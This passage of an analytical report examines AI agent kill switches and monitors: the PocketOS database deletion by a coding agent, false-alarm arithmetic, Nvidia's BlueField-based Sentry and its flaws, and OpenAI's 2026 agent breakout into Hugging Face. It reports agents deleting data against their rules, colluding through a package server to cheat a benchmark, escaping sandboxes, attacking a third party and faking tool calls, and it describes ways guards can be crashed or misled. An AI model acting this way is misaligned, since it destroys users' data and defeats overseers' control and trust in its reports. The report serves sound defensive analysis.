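| After 30 hours | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data | Only recovery |
| Later | Railway recovers the database | |

The agent technically had permission. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request carried a valid key and that Railway treated it like a command from any other program. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key gave access to everything in the account. Crane blames Railway for not warning customers about this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

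A narrower key might not have protected the production database. The workspace and project keys that Abdelwahab describes are restricted in where they work, but not in which operations they allow. A key limited to testing would have kept the database safe, but PocketOS probably needed a key for its live domains, and a key that worked on the live system might also have been able to delete the database.

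The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Those rules were a behavioural control and did not restrict the key, which permitted destructive commands.

A guard on PocketOS's side also had less than nine seconds to act, because it had to stop the request before it left. Once Railway had the request, its computers were doing the deleting, so cutting off the agent would probably have changed nothing.

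Railway was in a better position to prevent the loss. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted eleven days before PocketOS's, a Railway employee (2026) explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to the API. A person who takes ten minutes to notice a deletion can now reverse it, even if detection doesn't improve.

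### A rule, a classifier and a person

Only some fixed rules could have prevented the deletion. If OpenShell had stopped the agent from reading the file that contained the key, the agent couldn't have sent a valid request. A network rule would have been harder to write because Railway's interface uses GraphQL, which puts the command in the body of the request. Adding a domain and deleting a database are both POST requests to the same path, so a rule based only on methods and paths would have had to allow both or block both.

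An automatic classifier doesn't need a rule for every dangerous command. It could compare the deletion with the agent's assignment and find that a testing job gave no reason for it. According to Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026), Check Point's system provides protection in under 50 milliseconds. An inline classifier that fast could have blocked the request, but one working on a copy of the traffic would probably have been too late.

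Jim Sherlock of ProCircular suggested to IT Brew that companies send agents' calls through a gateway that looks for spikes in activity or unusually large data pulls. This kind of anomaly detection would not have helped in the PocketOS case, because the agent sent one short request.

A person reading an alert could not have stopped the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but more than 60 times as long as the deletion took. Many companies would be slower. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

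People are still useful when harm builds up slowly or can be reversed. A person who notices after half an hour that an agent has been copying records can prevent the rest from leaving. People can also learn things no monitor has access to, for example by phoning the colleague who started the job.

### What tests of agent monitors have found

Nvidia's launch announcements give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for Sentry. Researchers have published figures for other guards, mostly from simulated jobs in which an attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful. These tests usually measure how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. They differ too much to rank the guards, but they show how much useful work a guard can disrupt.

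Strict rules can prevent most direct attacks, but they can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. In six of the areas tested, it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9 to 2.5 percent. The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 60.2 to 24.3 percent. The guard had no control over attacks that needed no tool call, such as those that only required the agent to write a harmful answer, and their success rate fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

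A looser rule disrupts less but often misses attacks that use tools the agent needs for its job. In *Sapien* (2026), a simple list of allowed tools blocked 32.4 percent of 212 such attacks. Sapien's own rules can depend on earlier steps in the task. In one example, an agent answering an email could write only to its sender. These rules blocked 64.6 percent of the attacks, and most of the rest relied on the content of a permitted action, such as the text of a message.

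Trained classifiers can interfere less with legitimate work. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of examples with the same history, one ending in a safe action and the other in an unsafe one. This taught it to judge the action instead of reacting to a suspicious-looking situation. In two sets of tests, it reduced successful attacks by 77.3 percent on average, while agents' scores on legitimate work fell by only 2.8 percentage points. That is a good trade for many companies, but more than a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded without the guard still succeeded.

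*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that its guard, COBRA, wrongly blocked something in four of 138 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 2.9 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 7 percent.

### A thousand mistaken stops

Even a classifier much better than these can be wrong most of the times it stops an agent. Suppose a cloud company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. Its classifier detects 99 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If every alarm stops an agent, the daily totals are:

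Correct stops: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Mistaken stops: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The classifier catches nearly every harmful agent, but only about one stop in a hundred is correct, because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. For half the stops to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. At COBRA's measured rate of 2.9 percent, the classifier would wrongly stop about 29,000 sessions a day.

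Judging every event instead of every session makes the problem harder. The security company Sweet Security analyses more than a billion events a day and flags actions outside an agent's normal behaviour, according to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026). At that volume, one false alarm per million events would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

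The cloud company could have people review the alarms before shutting anything down. At five minutes each, the 1,010 daily alarms would take 84 hours to review, which is more than ten people's full working days. The reviewers would also come to expect false alarms, which would make it easier to dismiss a real one.

A cheaper option is to add a second automatic check. If it cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 99 percent of the real ones, about ten mistaken stops a day would remain, alongside nearly ten correct ones. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless jobs, so the improvement would be smaller.

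This arithmetic supports Ariel Parnes's objection to CrowdStrike's switch. Parnes agreed that a kill switch is a useful brake but told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The security team has to detect the harm, work out which agent is responsible and act in time. It must also be able to prove afterwards what the agent did.

Identifying the agent can be difficult even when the harm is obvious. Railway received a request with a PocketOS key, and an agent, an employee or an automated script could have sent it. PocketOS could at least ask its agent what had happened. If 50 agents had been sharing that key, the company might have had to stop all 50. This is a good reason to combine a network switch with the separate identities that Sherlock and Trzupek recommend.

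### What a mistaken stop costs

Whether a thousand mistaken stops a day is too many depends on what each one costs. Suppose a mistaken stop wastes £200 of staff time. The company in the example makes about 100 of them for every harmful agent it catches, so each catch costs about £20,000. The stops are worth making only if catching a harmful agent prevents more than £20,000 of damage on average.

Preventing a deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably be worth the false alarms. The company temporarily had to restore a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Asking a person to confirm each deletion of a production database would take very little time in comparison. An operator can therefore accept many false alarms on a few irreversible actions and be much more reluctant to interrupt ordinary work.

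Some interruptions cost far more than £200. If an agent stops 60 percent of the way through moving customer records to a new database, the company is left with records in both databases, and restarting carelessly may create duplicates. The operator can limit this by moving the records in small batches that either finish or can be undone. A guard that stops the agent between batches then does less harm than one that cuts the connection at a random moment. But if the agent is sending the records to a thief, waiting for the batch to finish gives the thief more records.

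Other services may depend on the agent that stops, and a classifier's score alone is weak grounds for interrupting them all.

Figure, Gecko Robotics and Skild AI are building robots and other physical systems with OpenShell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). Disconnecting physical machines takes more care, because a two-legged robot that loses its connection mid-step could fall on someone. It needs an onboard controller that can bring it to a safe position without the model.

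A stop can also make the operator wrongly think the danger is over. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a dashboard could be quiet while another system is still processing a payment. The same article reports that guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports being able to cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Staff would still have to check other systems for payments in progress.

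### Steering the agent back

Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort and that most agents need redirecting instead, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, the company says, an automatic system should stop it immediately because a person can't react fast enough. But Check Point thinks the problem is much more often that an agent is too determined to finish its job and uses a forbidden tool or deletes files when it meets an obstacle. The PocketOS agent fits this description well.

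Check Point's alternative, "agentic steering", compares each planned action with the original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. At PocketOS, it might have blocked the deletion and told the agent to ask Crane for the correct credential.

In Check Point's experiment, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security. ETN gives no numbers for either result and notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Outside evidence matters because Check Point sells security software for agents.

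*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses database tables to record what an agent and its harness are doing. The system tracks which data flows into each action and checks these flows against written policies, which could, for example, forbid putting one customer's address in an email to another. If an action breaks a policy, the system returns feedback tailored to the situation so that the agent can find a safe way to continue. On a set of test tasks called AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did without any defence.

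Other researchers use similar loops. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same point. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent either refuse a harmful request or revise an action that can be made safe, and the guard checks the revision too. The loop also needs a limit on retries. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that runs out of retries is permanently blocked from making that tool call, and a person receives an alert with the full history.

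Steering an agent instead of stopping it makes false alarms much less harmful. A mistaken stop may end a job, but a mistaken correction might only make the agent query its model again. A company running a million sessions could tolerate a thousand mistaken corrections a day.

Feedback doesn't always help the agent finish the task, though. *LEANGUARD* also tested its guard with feedback, and found 1,918 harmless cases that the agent solved without the guard but failed with it. An explanation is of little use if the rules leave no permitted way to do the job. Feedback could also help an agent hijacked by an attacker, which could use each explanation to work out what the guard blocks and then try a version that gets through. Check Point's distinction between hijacked and overeager agents is therefore sensible, but the guard must be able to tell them apart, and at first they may look the same.

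### Tests that would settle the matter

Most of the figures come from people testing their own guards. Independent testers could compare different guards on the same realistic jobs, including some modelled on real accidents. One test might give a coding agent a credential that doesn't match and leave a powerful key in an unrelated file. Others should involve slow leaks, hijacked agents, and long jobs that are unusual but harmless.

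For each harmful session, the testers should time all four parts of the delay and measure the damage done before the cut took effect. For Sentry, they would need separate results for violations of a fixed rule, changes found in a memory scan and behaviour that only a classifier could flag. They should also run the same jobs with steering instead of stopping, and count how many interrupted tasks someone later had to repair.

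The test needs many harmless sessions. If a guard raises no false alarms in 3,000 of them, testers can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a rate just below 0.1 percent would still mean nearly a thousand mistaken stops a day in the example above. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than ten a day, testers would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

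## Whether the watching hardware can itself be trusted

A monitor, however accurate, is useless once an agent has switched it off. Nvidia addresses this by running the monitor on a separate computer, its BlueField card. This prevents the simplest attack, in which a program with administrator rights shuts down the security software. But Nvidia has had to fix flaws that let a user on the host's side run code on the card. Its description of BlueField's security software therefore goes too far in saying that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies the card enforces, even from a host they control.

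### What separates the card from the host

A BlueField-4 has its own memory, operating system and processor, which NVIDIA said at the card's launch is a Grace chip. Administrator rights on the host therefore don't give any rights on the card, and an agent that crashes the host's kernel doesn't crash Sentry.

The card also checks its own software as it starts up. Each program verifies the digital signature of the next one before running it, so the card should refuse software that an agent has altered. According to NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Version*, when a BlueField card receives an update it can't authenticate, it halts the installation and locks the recovery path, and the update hangs indefinitely. But a signature proves only who made the software, and an agent could exploit a flaw in genuine software without replacing it.

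Administrators can also manage the card over a separate network. In its guide to running Argus on BlueField-3, NVIDIA describes a "zero-trust" mode in which administrators control the card through a small extra processor called a baseboard management controller (BMC), and the host sees only an ordinary network card. This protection depends on a setting, because BlueField cards also have a mode in which the host can install the card's software. In that mode, an agent with administrator rights on the host could install it too.

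### Where the card and the host still meet

The card can't be completely separated from the host, because it has to carry the host's traffic. The two exchange data and commands over PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its plug-in cards. The card can also provide "virtual functions", slices that each look like a whole network card, so that every virtual machine can have its own. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide sets the number at 46. Software in any virtual machine with a slice can send commands straight to the card.

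Sentry's more advanced features need further connections to the host. Argus has to read its memory, and Vault has to interpret its file requests. Lockwood notes that Nvidia's BlueField-4 storage product depends on virtio-fs, a standard for sharing files with virtual machines. Each of these interfaces adds code on the card that handles messages from an untrusted machine, and a bug in that code can give that machine control of the card.

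Over about a year, Nvidia disclosed the following flaws in BlueField, DOCA and related management software. The numbers are scores on a common 0-to-10 severity scale, where 9 and above is critical. ConnectX is Nvidia's line of simpler network cards.

| Disclosed | Part affected | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | BlueField's management interface | Change the card's configuration | High |
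| September 2025 | Two DOCA software packages | Gain extra privileges | High |
| October 2025 | Management interface of BlueField and ConnectX | Run code | Medium |
| July 1, 2026 | Command interface of BlueField and ConnectX (two flaws) | Run code on the card | Critical (9.0) |
| July 28, 2026 | BlueField-3's virtual network interface | Run code | Critical (9.0) |
| September 22, 2026 | NICo, which manages servers and their DPUs (14 flaws) | Several things, including use a built-in credential | 1 critical (9.8), 5 high, 8 medium |

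The July 1 flaws are the clearest evidence against "cannot". According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an attacker needed only access to a virtual function. The invoice agent would have had that access if it had taken over a virtual machine with its own slice of the card. The July 28 flaw required even less access, just an ordinary user's rights inside a virtual machine.

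Nvidia has released fixes for all of these flaws, and publishing them doesn't necessarily mean it makes more mistakes than its rivals. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that Nvidia found the virtual network flaw itself and that nobody had reported an attack using it. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fix to the day of the disclosure. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) summarises the September 2025 bulletin. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called the BlueField flaw the most dangerous in that bulletin but reported no known attacks. All of these flaws were in the card's firmware and supporting software, not in Sentry, which is newer, so outsiders have had less time to look for flaws in it.

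A fix doesn't help until it reaches the machine. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* for October 2025 covered a flaw that Dell didn't address for its own servers until March 2026, in *DSA-2026-121*. Dell's *DSA-2026-119*, which covers part of NVIDIA's September bulletin, also came out in 2026. Updating a DPU can also interrupt the machine's work. According to NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide, the installation pauses by default until an administrator allows it to continue.

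The sandbox has needed fixes as well. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) warned of vulnerabilities in multiple versions of OpenShell and NemoClaw. The best argument for having two layers is that an agent must get through both to escape completely.

The second layer adds less protection if the agents that can defeat the first can also defeat the second. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can break out of the sandbox and take over the host, and one in 1,000 can take over the card from there. If the two abilities were unrelated, only one agent in a million could do both. But finding flaws in a kernel and in a network card takes similar skills. If half the agents that could take over the host could also take over the card, one in 2,000 could do both.

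### Who can give the guard orders

An agent doesn't have to attack the card if it can log in as the card's administrator. Large operators configure thousands of cards through management software, and anyone who controls that software controls the cards.

Nvidia's own management software, NICo, sets up DPUs and isolates customers' networks from each other, according to Nvidia's *What is NICo?* Nvidia says the software's design principles begin with "The machine is untrustworthy", which is the right assumption about a host that runs agents. But NICo itself had the most severe flaw in the table. Its developers had written a credential into the code, so every copy contained the same one. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the other flaws included an important function that didn't require a login. The flaws affected every version up to 1.9, and Nvidia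 fixed them in 2.0.

Passwords create a more ordinary risk. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide tells administrators to set the same BMC password on every DPU and store it in a settings file on the machine they work from. This is an example setup, and a careful company would restrict access to the file. But the PocketOS agent deleted a database using a key it had found in an unrelated file. If an administrator ran a coding agent on the machine that stores the BMC password, the agent might find the password and use it to control every DPU without exploiting any flaw.

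The remedy is to keep agents off the machines that manage the guard and to close the management network to every machine where agents run. An operator should also require two people to approve any change that weakens the policy on many cards at once. This would slow legitimate changes, so it makes sense to exempt those that only tighten restrictions.

### Reading encrypted memory

Argus can check which programs are running only if it can read the host's memory, but some customers pay for hardware that prevents this. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the processor. Other devices in the server that try to read this memory either get unreadable data or are denied access. A bank running an agent on a rented server might want this protection so that the cloud company's staff can't read the bank's customer records.

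Confidential computing protects the bank from people outside its virtual machine by closing the machine's memory to every outside device. Argus must have access to that memory to protect the operator from programs inside the machine, so the two can't both be used on the same memory. Nvidia also sells confidential computing on its Vera Rubin racks, so customers may well want both.

The *DOCA Argus Service Guide* doesn't resolve the conflict. It lists support for Linux on physical machines, in virtual machines and in containers. NVIDIA had tested Argus with only one type of virtualisation software, KVM, and still planned to add Windows support. Kata containers, which each run in their own small virtual machine, worked only if the operator had enabled support for the DPU. The guide's list of limitations doesn't mention encrypted memory, so a customer who needs encrypted memory should ask for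 a demonstration.

The bank has two partial solutions. It could keep the encryption and rely on Tower and a short list of addresses, since neither needs access to the host's memory, but it could no longer check which program sent a request. Newer hardware also lets a virtual machine give a particular device access to its protected memory once the device has proved its identity. Giving the DPU this access would restore the check, but on a rented server the cloud company usually controls the DPU, and the bank encrypted its memory to keep the cloud company out.

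Opening memory to Argus creates a security risk even where nobody uses encryption. The guide requires Argus to run with full privileges on the card to read the host's entire memory. An attacker who took over the card could presumably read it too, and might find the real keys that OpenShell keeps away from the agent. Computers normally limit which parts of memory a device may reach, but the guide tells the operator to relax this protection in the host's start-up settings if Argus's readings fail.

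That instruction also qualifies the claim that Argus is independent of the host. An agent with administrator rights could change the start-up settings back, and on some machines Argus might then be unable to read memory after the next restart. Argus also relies on the kernel's own records of running programs, so an agent that took over the kernel could write false records into memory, which NVIDIA calls "the authoritative source of truth" about a system's activity. The separate card protects the software that reads the records but doesn't ensure that the records are accurate. Argus can make falsification harder by looking for contradictions between records.

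Argus can also reach a limit on how many programs or open files it monitors, and it reports when this happens. The operator should treat that report, or any loss of readings, as a reason to investigate the host.

### What happens when the guard breaks

Guards also fail by accident. When one does, the operator can either let traffic continue (failing open), which leaves agents unwatched, or stop it (failing closed), which turns every fault in the guard into an outage.

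Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and the guard on each is out of action for one hour a year. On average, about one machine has no working guard at any moment:

10,000 hours without a guard ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 1.1

If the guards fail closed, the company loses 10,000 machine-hours of agents' work a year, and if they fail open, agents work unwatched for the same number of hours. The risk from failing open is small if failures are random, since an incident on a given machine has only a one in 8,760 chance of starting while its guard is down. The risk is large if an agent can crash the guard, because the agent can then choose when it is unwatched.

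Outsiders have been able to crash DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool that reports the temperature, memory use and errors of graphics chips. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the tool, hundreds of which had the flaw that let outsiders crash it. The researchers first assumed that the operators had configured it badly, but then reproduced the problem with Nvidia's official version, unchanged. DCGM Exporter runs on the host and doesn't block anything, so it's a much easier target than Sentry. But it shows the danger of failing open, because a crash would have left the operator unable to monitor chips that were still working.

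If the whole Sentry card lost power, it would fail closed, since the host would lose the network connection that runs through it. An agent with a model on the same machine could still carry on unwatched. If only Argus failed, it would report that it was offline, and traffic would continue unless Tower's rules required a fresh reading from it.

A crash in Tower matters most, because Tower inspects the requests. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide sets one of the card's software switches to "secure" mode, so the switch won't start forwarding traffic by its own rules if it loses contact with its controller. This is a good precaution, but it doesn't determine what happens to requests on their way to Tower if Tower crashes. A buyer can find out by stopping Tower while a test agent is working.

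The operator may also lose contact with a guard that is still running. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Version* warns that DOCA's management service, in its default configuration, may unexpectedly lose its connection to the card. The card might keep enforcing its last policy, but an order to quarantine an agent wouldn't reach it through that service. An operator could make the guard fail closed in that case too, as OpenAI's Control Room does, but then any failure of the management network would cause an outage.

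Whether the guard fails open or closed should depend on the agent. Nvidia's strictest profile, for frontier models, makes sense only with a guard that fails closed. For an agent that sorts a public reading list, failing open and alerting someone is probably fine. The invoice agent falls in between. If Tower crashed, the card's hardware filter could block the path to the model but leave the connection to the accounting service open for a few minutes so a half-finished entry could go through. A script the agent had left behind could also use that connection, which is a reason to keep the period short.

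### A switch can also be a weapon

Anyone who takes over a kill switch can use it to shut down systems that are working properly. Critics raised this objection to an earlier, more drastic idea, that governments should be able to disable AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed one version, in which chips need a regulator's licence to keep working normally. They acknowledged that attackers could target such a mechanism.

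A year later, Nvidia faced trouble in China over suspicion that its chips already contained such switches. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the Chinese regulator's allegation that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied this, most fully in a statement that MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to David Reber Jr., its chief security officer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese and also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips.

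In its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that hardware kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Thirteen months later, it announced Sentry, which newspapers called a kill switch. The two are consistent because the statement made an exception for optional software that the user controls, and Sentry fits that exception when a company installs it on its own machines. Sentry is also on the network card, not in the graphics chip, as Hardwareluxx points out.

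Nvidia's objection about consent mostly doesn't apply to Sentry. The company compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but with Sentry, the hardware's owner holds the switch. If a customer rents the server, the cloud company may hold it instead.

Nvidia also objected that a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw. Sentry is software, so Nvidia can patch it and customers can remove it. This answers the objection well if customers install the patches.

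The objection about single points of failure does apply to Sentry. An attacker who gained control of a company's management system might be able to quarantine every machine at once, and a ransomware gang could demand money to reconnect them. The quarantine works in milliseconds, so the attack could be nearly as fast. Nvidia's remedy in the 2025 statement was "defense in depth", meaning several safeguards so that no one flaw can shut down a system. For Sentry, that would mean splitting machines among several management systems, limiting how many one order can quarantine, and keeping a way to reconnect them without the management system.

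Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as proof that central access to everyone's secrets is dangerous, and the example also applies in part to Tower. The chip, an American government project of 1993, offered strong encryption but kept a way for the government to read the messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Tower creates similar central access on a smaller scale, because it decrypts all the agents' traffic in one place. The political objection doesn't apply because the operator holds the keys, not a government, but someone who stole the keys could still use them to read the traffic.

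Foreign customers have one more reason for caution, which is that a government could in principle order Nvidia to change the card's software, as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June. The customer decides when to use Sentry, but Nvidia supplies the authenticated software it runs on. There is no evidence that Nvidia can trigger a quarantine on a customer's machine, or that any government has asked it to. A customer worried about this can delay updates and inspect them first, but this leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

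### One supplier for the agent and its guard

In a full Vera Rubin system, Nvidia supplies both the hardware that runs the agent and the hardware that monitors it. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia’s scale-in play*, argues that this should make customers trust agents sooner, and that it "deepens Nvidia’s foothold on the ecosystem". Both claims seem likely. Parts from one company tend to work better together, and Nvidia can connect Sentry to the host in ways that an outside supplier might find difficult.

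If one company makes both the agent's machine and the hardware that monitors it, the two may fail together. Engineers at the same company often share code, tools and assumptions, and someone who stole Nvidia's software-signing keys might be able to attack several layers at once. A faulty update could do similar damage without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

A company that builds its safety procedures around Sentry will also find it harder to buy its next servers from another vendor. Tower's rules are fairly easy to move because Tower uses open-source programs, but Argus's memory readings and the filters in the card's hardware are harder to replace.

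Nvidia replied, according to Help Net Security, that OpenShell is open source and that developers can extend it to Arm and Intel platforms. Control Plane Labs agrees, in a critical blog post titled *Open Source, Closed Rack*, that OpenShell needs no Nvidia hardware and runs wherever Docker, the common container software, does. NICo is also open source, but Sentry still needs a BlueField card. Nvidia's reply is convincing for the sandbox but doesn't address the hardware guard, where dependence on Nvidia is greatest.

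Control Plane Labs also doubts that Nvidia's openness will last. When Nvidia bought Cumulus Networks in 2020, it promised that Cumulus Linux, an operating system for network switches, would keep supporting other manufacturers' hardware. Version 4.4 then dropped support for every switch chip except Nvidia's own. This precedent is a reason for concern, but OpenShell is better protected. It now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and if Nvidia loses interest in other companies' hardware, those companies can continue from the published code, though they would have to pay their own engineers to do it.

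An operator can keep Sentry but depend less on Nvidia by adding a second place to cut the connection, such as a firewall or network switch from another manufacturer. If a flaw or a bad update disabled every BlueField card in the building, this second device could still disconnect the machine, provided it has its own passwords and management system.

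## Whether these controls would have stopped the breakouts of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. When Nvidia launched its platform in September, Justin Boitano, who runs its enterprise computing business, told reporters that "this new security platform could have stopped the breach". According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (2026), he was judging "from what we know", and his claim held only if the platform "was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on".

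NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'* and ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* both quote Boitano's cautious wording, but they report more firmly that, according to Nvidia, the system "would have prevented" the break-in. Nvidia had agreed that month to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, which gave it a new interest in the example.

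Whether these controls would have stopped the breakouts depends mostly on what policy the lab would have been enforcing, which Boitano's statement doesn't specify. NVIDIA's own design advice is to state the exact paths a security claim covers, along with its assumptions and exclusions.

The incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of Nvidia's claim and the rival approaches. For each incident, the questions are whether default deny would have blocked the agents, whether a guard on the path to the model would have had evidence of the trouble, and whether a halt by the model's provider would have ended it sooner.

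### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes on its research network, with no direct internet access. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package service inside OpenAI's network. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and the agents found ways to send their own requests through it.

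OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another used Artifactory as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

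The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack gained the agents nothing, because the company's grader didn't run the check they were trying to fool.

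| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders of the July response didn't grasp its significance |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory, where some had become administrators | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter rules |
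| July 8 | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 |
| July 19–21 | Took control of some of OpenAI's own computers | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

OpenAI went 11 days without noticing that the agents were back on the internet. It discovered its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

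Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A control at the model provider therefore hindered the defender and did nothing to stop the attackers. Part of the attack also ended without intervention, as many of the agents, including the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had finished their runs by the morning of July 12.

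OpenAI already had something close to default deny around the sandboxes, and it did not stop the attack. On July 9, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, the package service. OpenShell would have produced the same result if its policy had allowed that service, which the agents needed for their work.

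More detailed rules about what the agents could ask Artifactory to do might have helped, but OpenAI's experience is discouraging. When it rebuilt Artifactory, it removed a shared credential, blocked the paths the agents had exploited and restricted the types of request they could make. The new version came online early on July 6, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later.

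A rule on the package server itself would have been more promising. A network card or firewall could have let that machine contact only a short list of software registries and blocked the agents' other requests. The first outside page they reached on July 8 was a public bug tracker, which would not have been on the list. Boitano's claim is plausible if we assume Nvidia's tools would have guarded both this server and the sandboxes. But the agents could still have exchanged messages inside the network, and given time they might have found a way to misuse a permitted registry. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that environment.

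Nvidia's Ali Golshan said at the same briefing that the tools can detect an agent that spawns sub-agents to get around a block. Detecting sub-agents wouldn't have kept these agents apart, because they came from separate test runs and met through a shared service.

A guard on the path to the model would have had plenty of evidence. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, in reasoning that OpenAI could read because it ran the models. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". But a guard on the network card of the sandbox's machine might have had access only to the agents' actions. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as the machines that carry out a model's actions, which suggests that the requests to the model started elsewhere.

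Even there, a guard outside the machine would have had one advantage over the agents' own records, because it records the traffic that leaves the machine whatever the transcript shows. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, showing one command while the machine ran another. All the cases they found were small tests.

About 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data, so an alarm from the guard within a day would have been early enough, provided somebody acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On June 27 OpenAI had an alert and a correct explanation of its cause, and it could have stopped the run.

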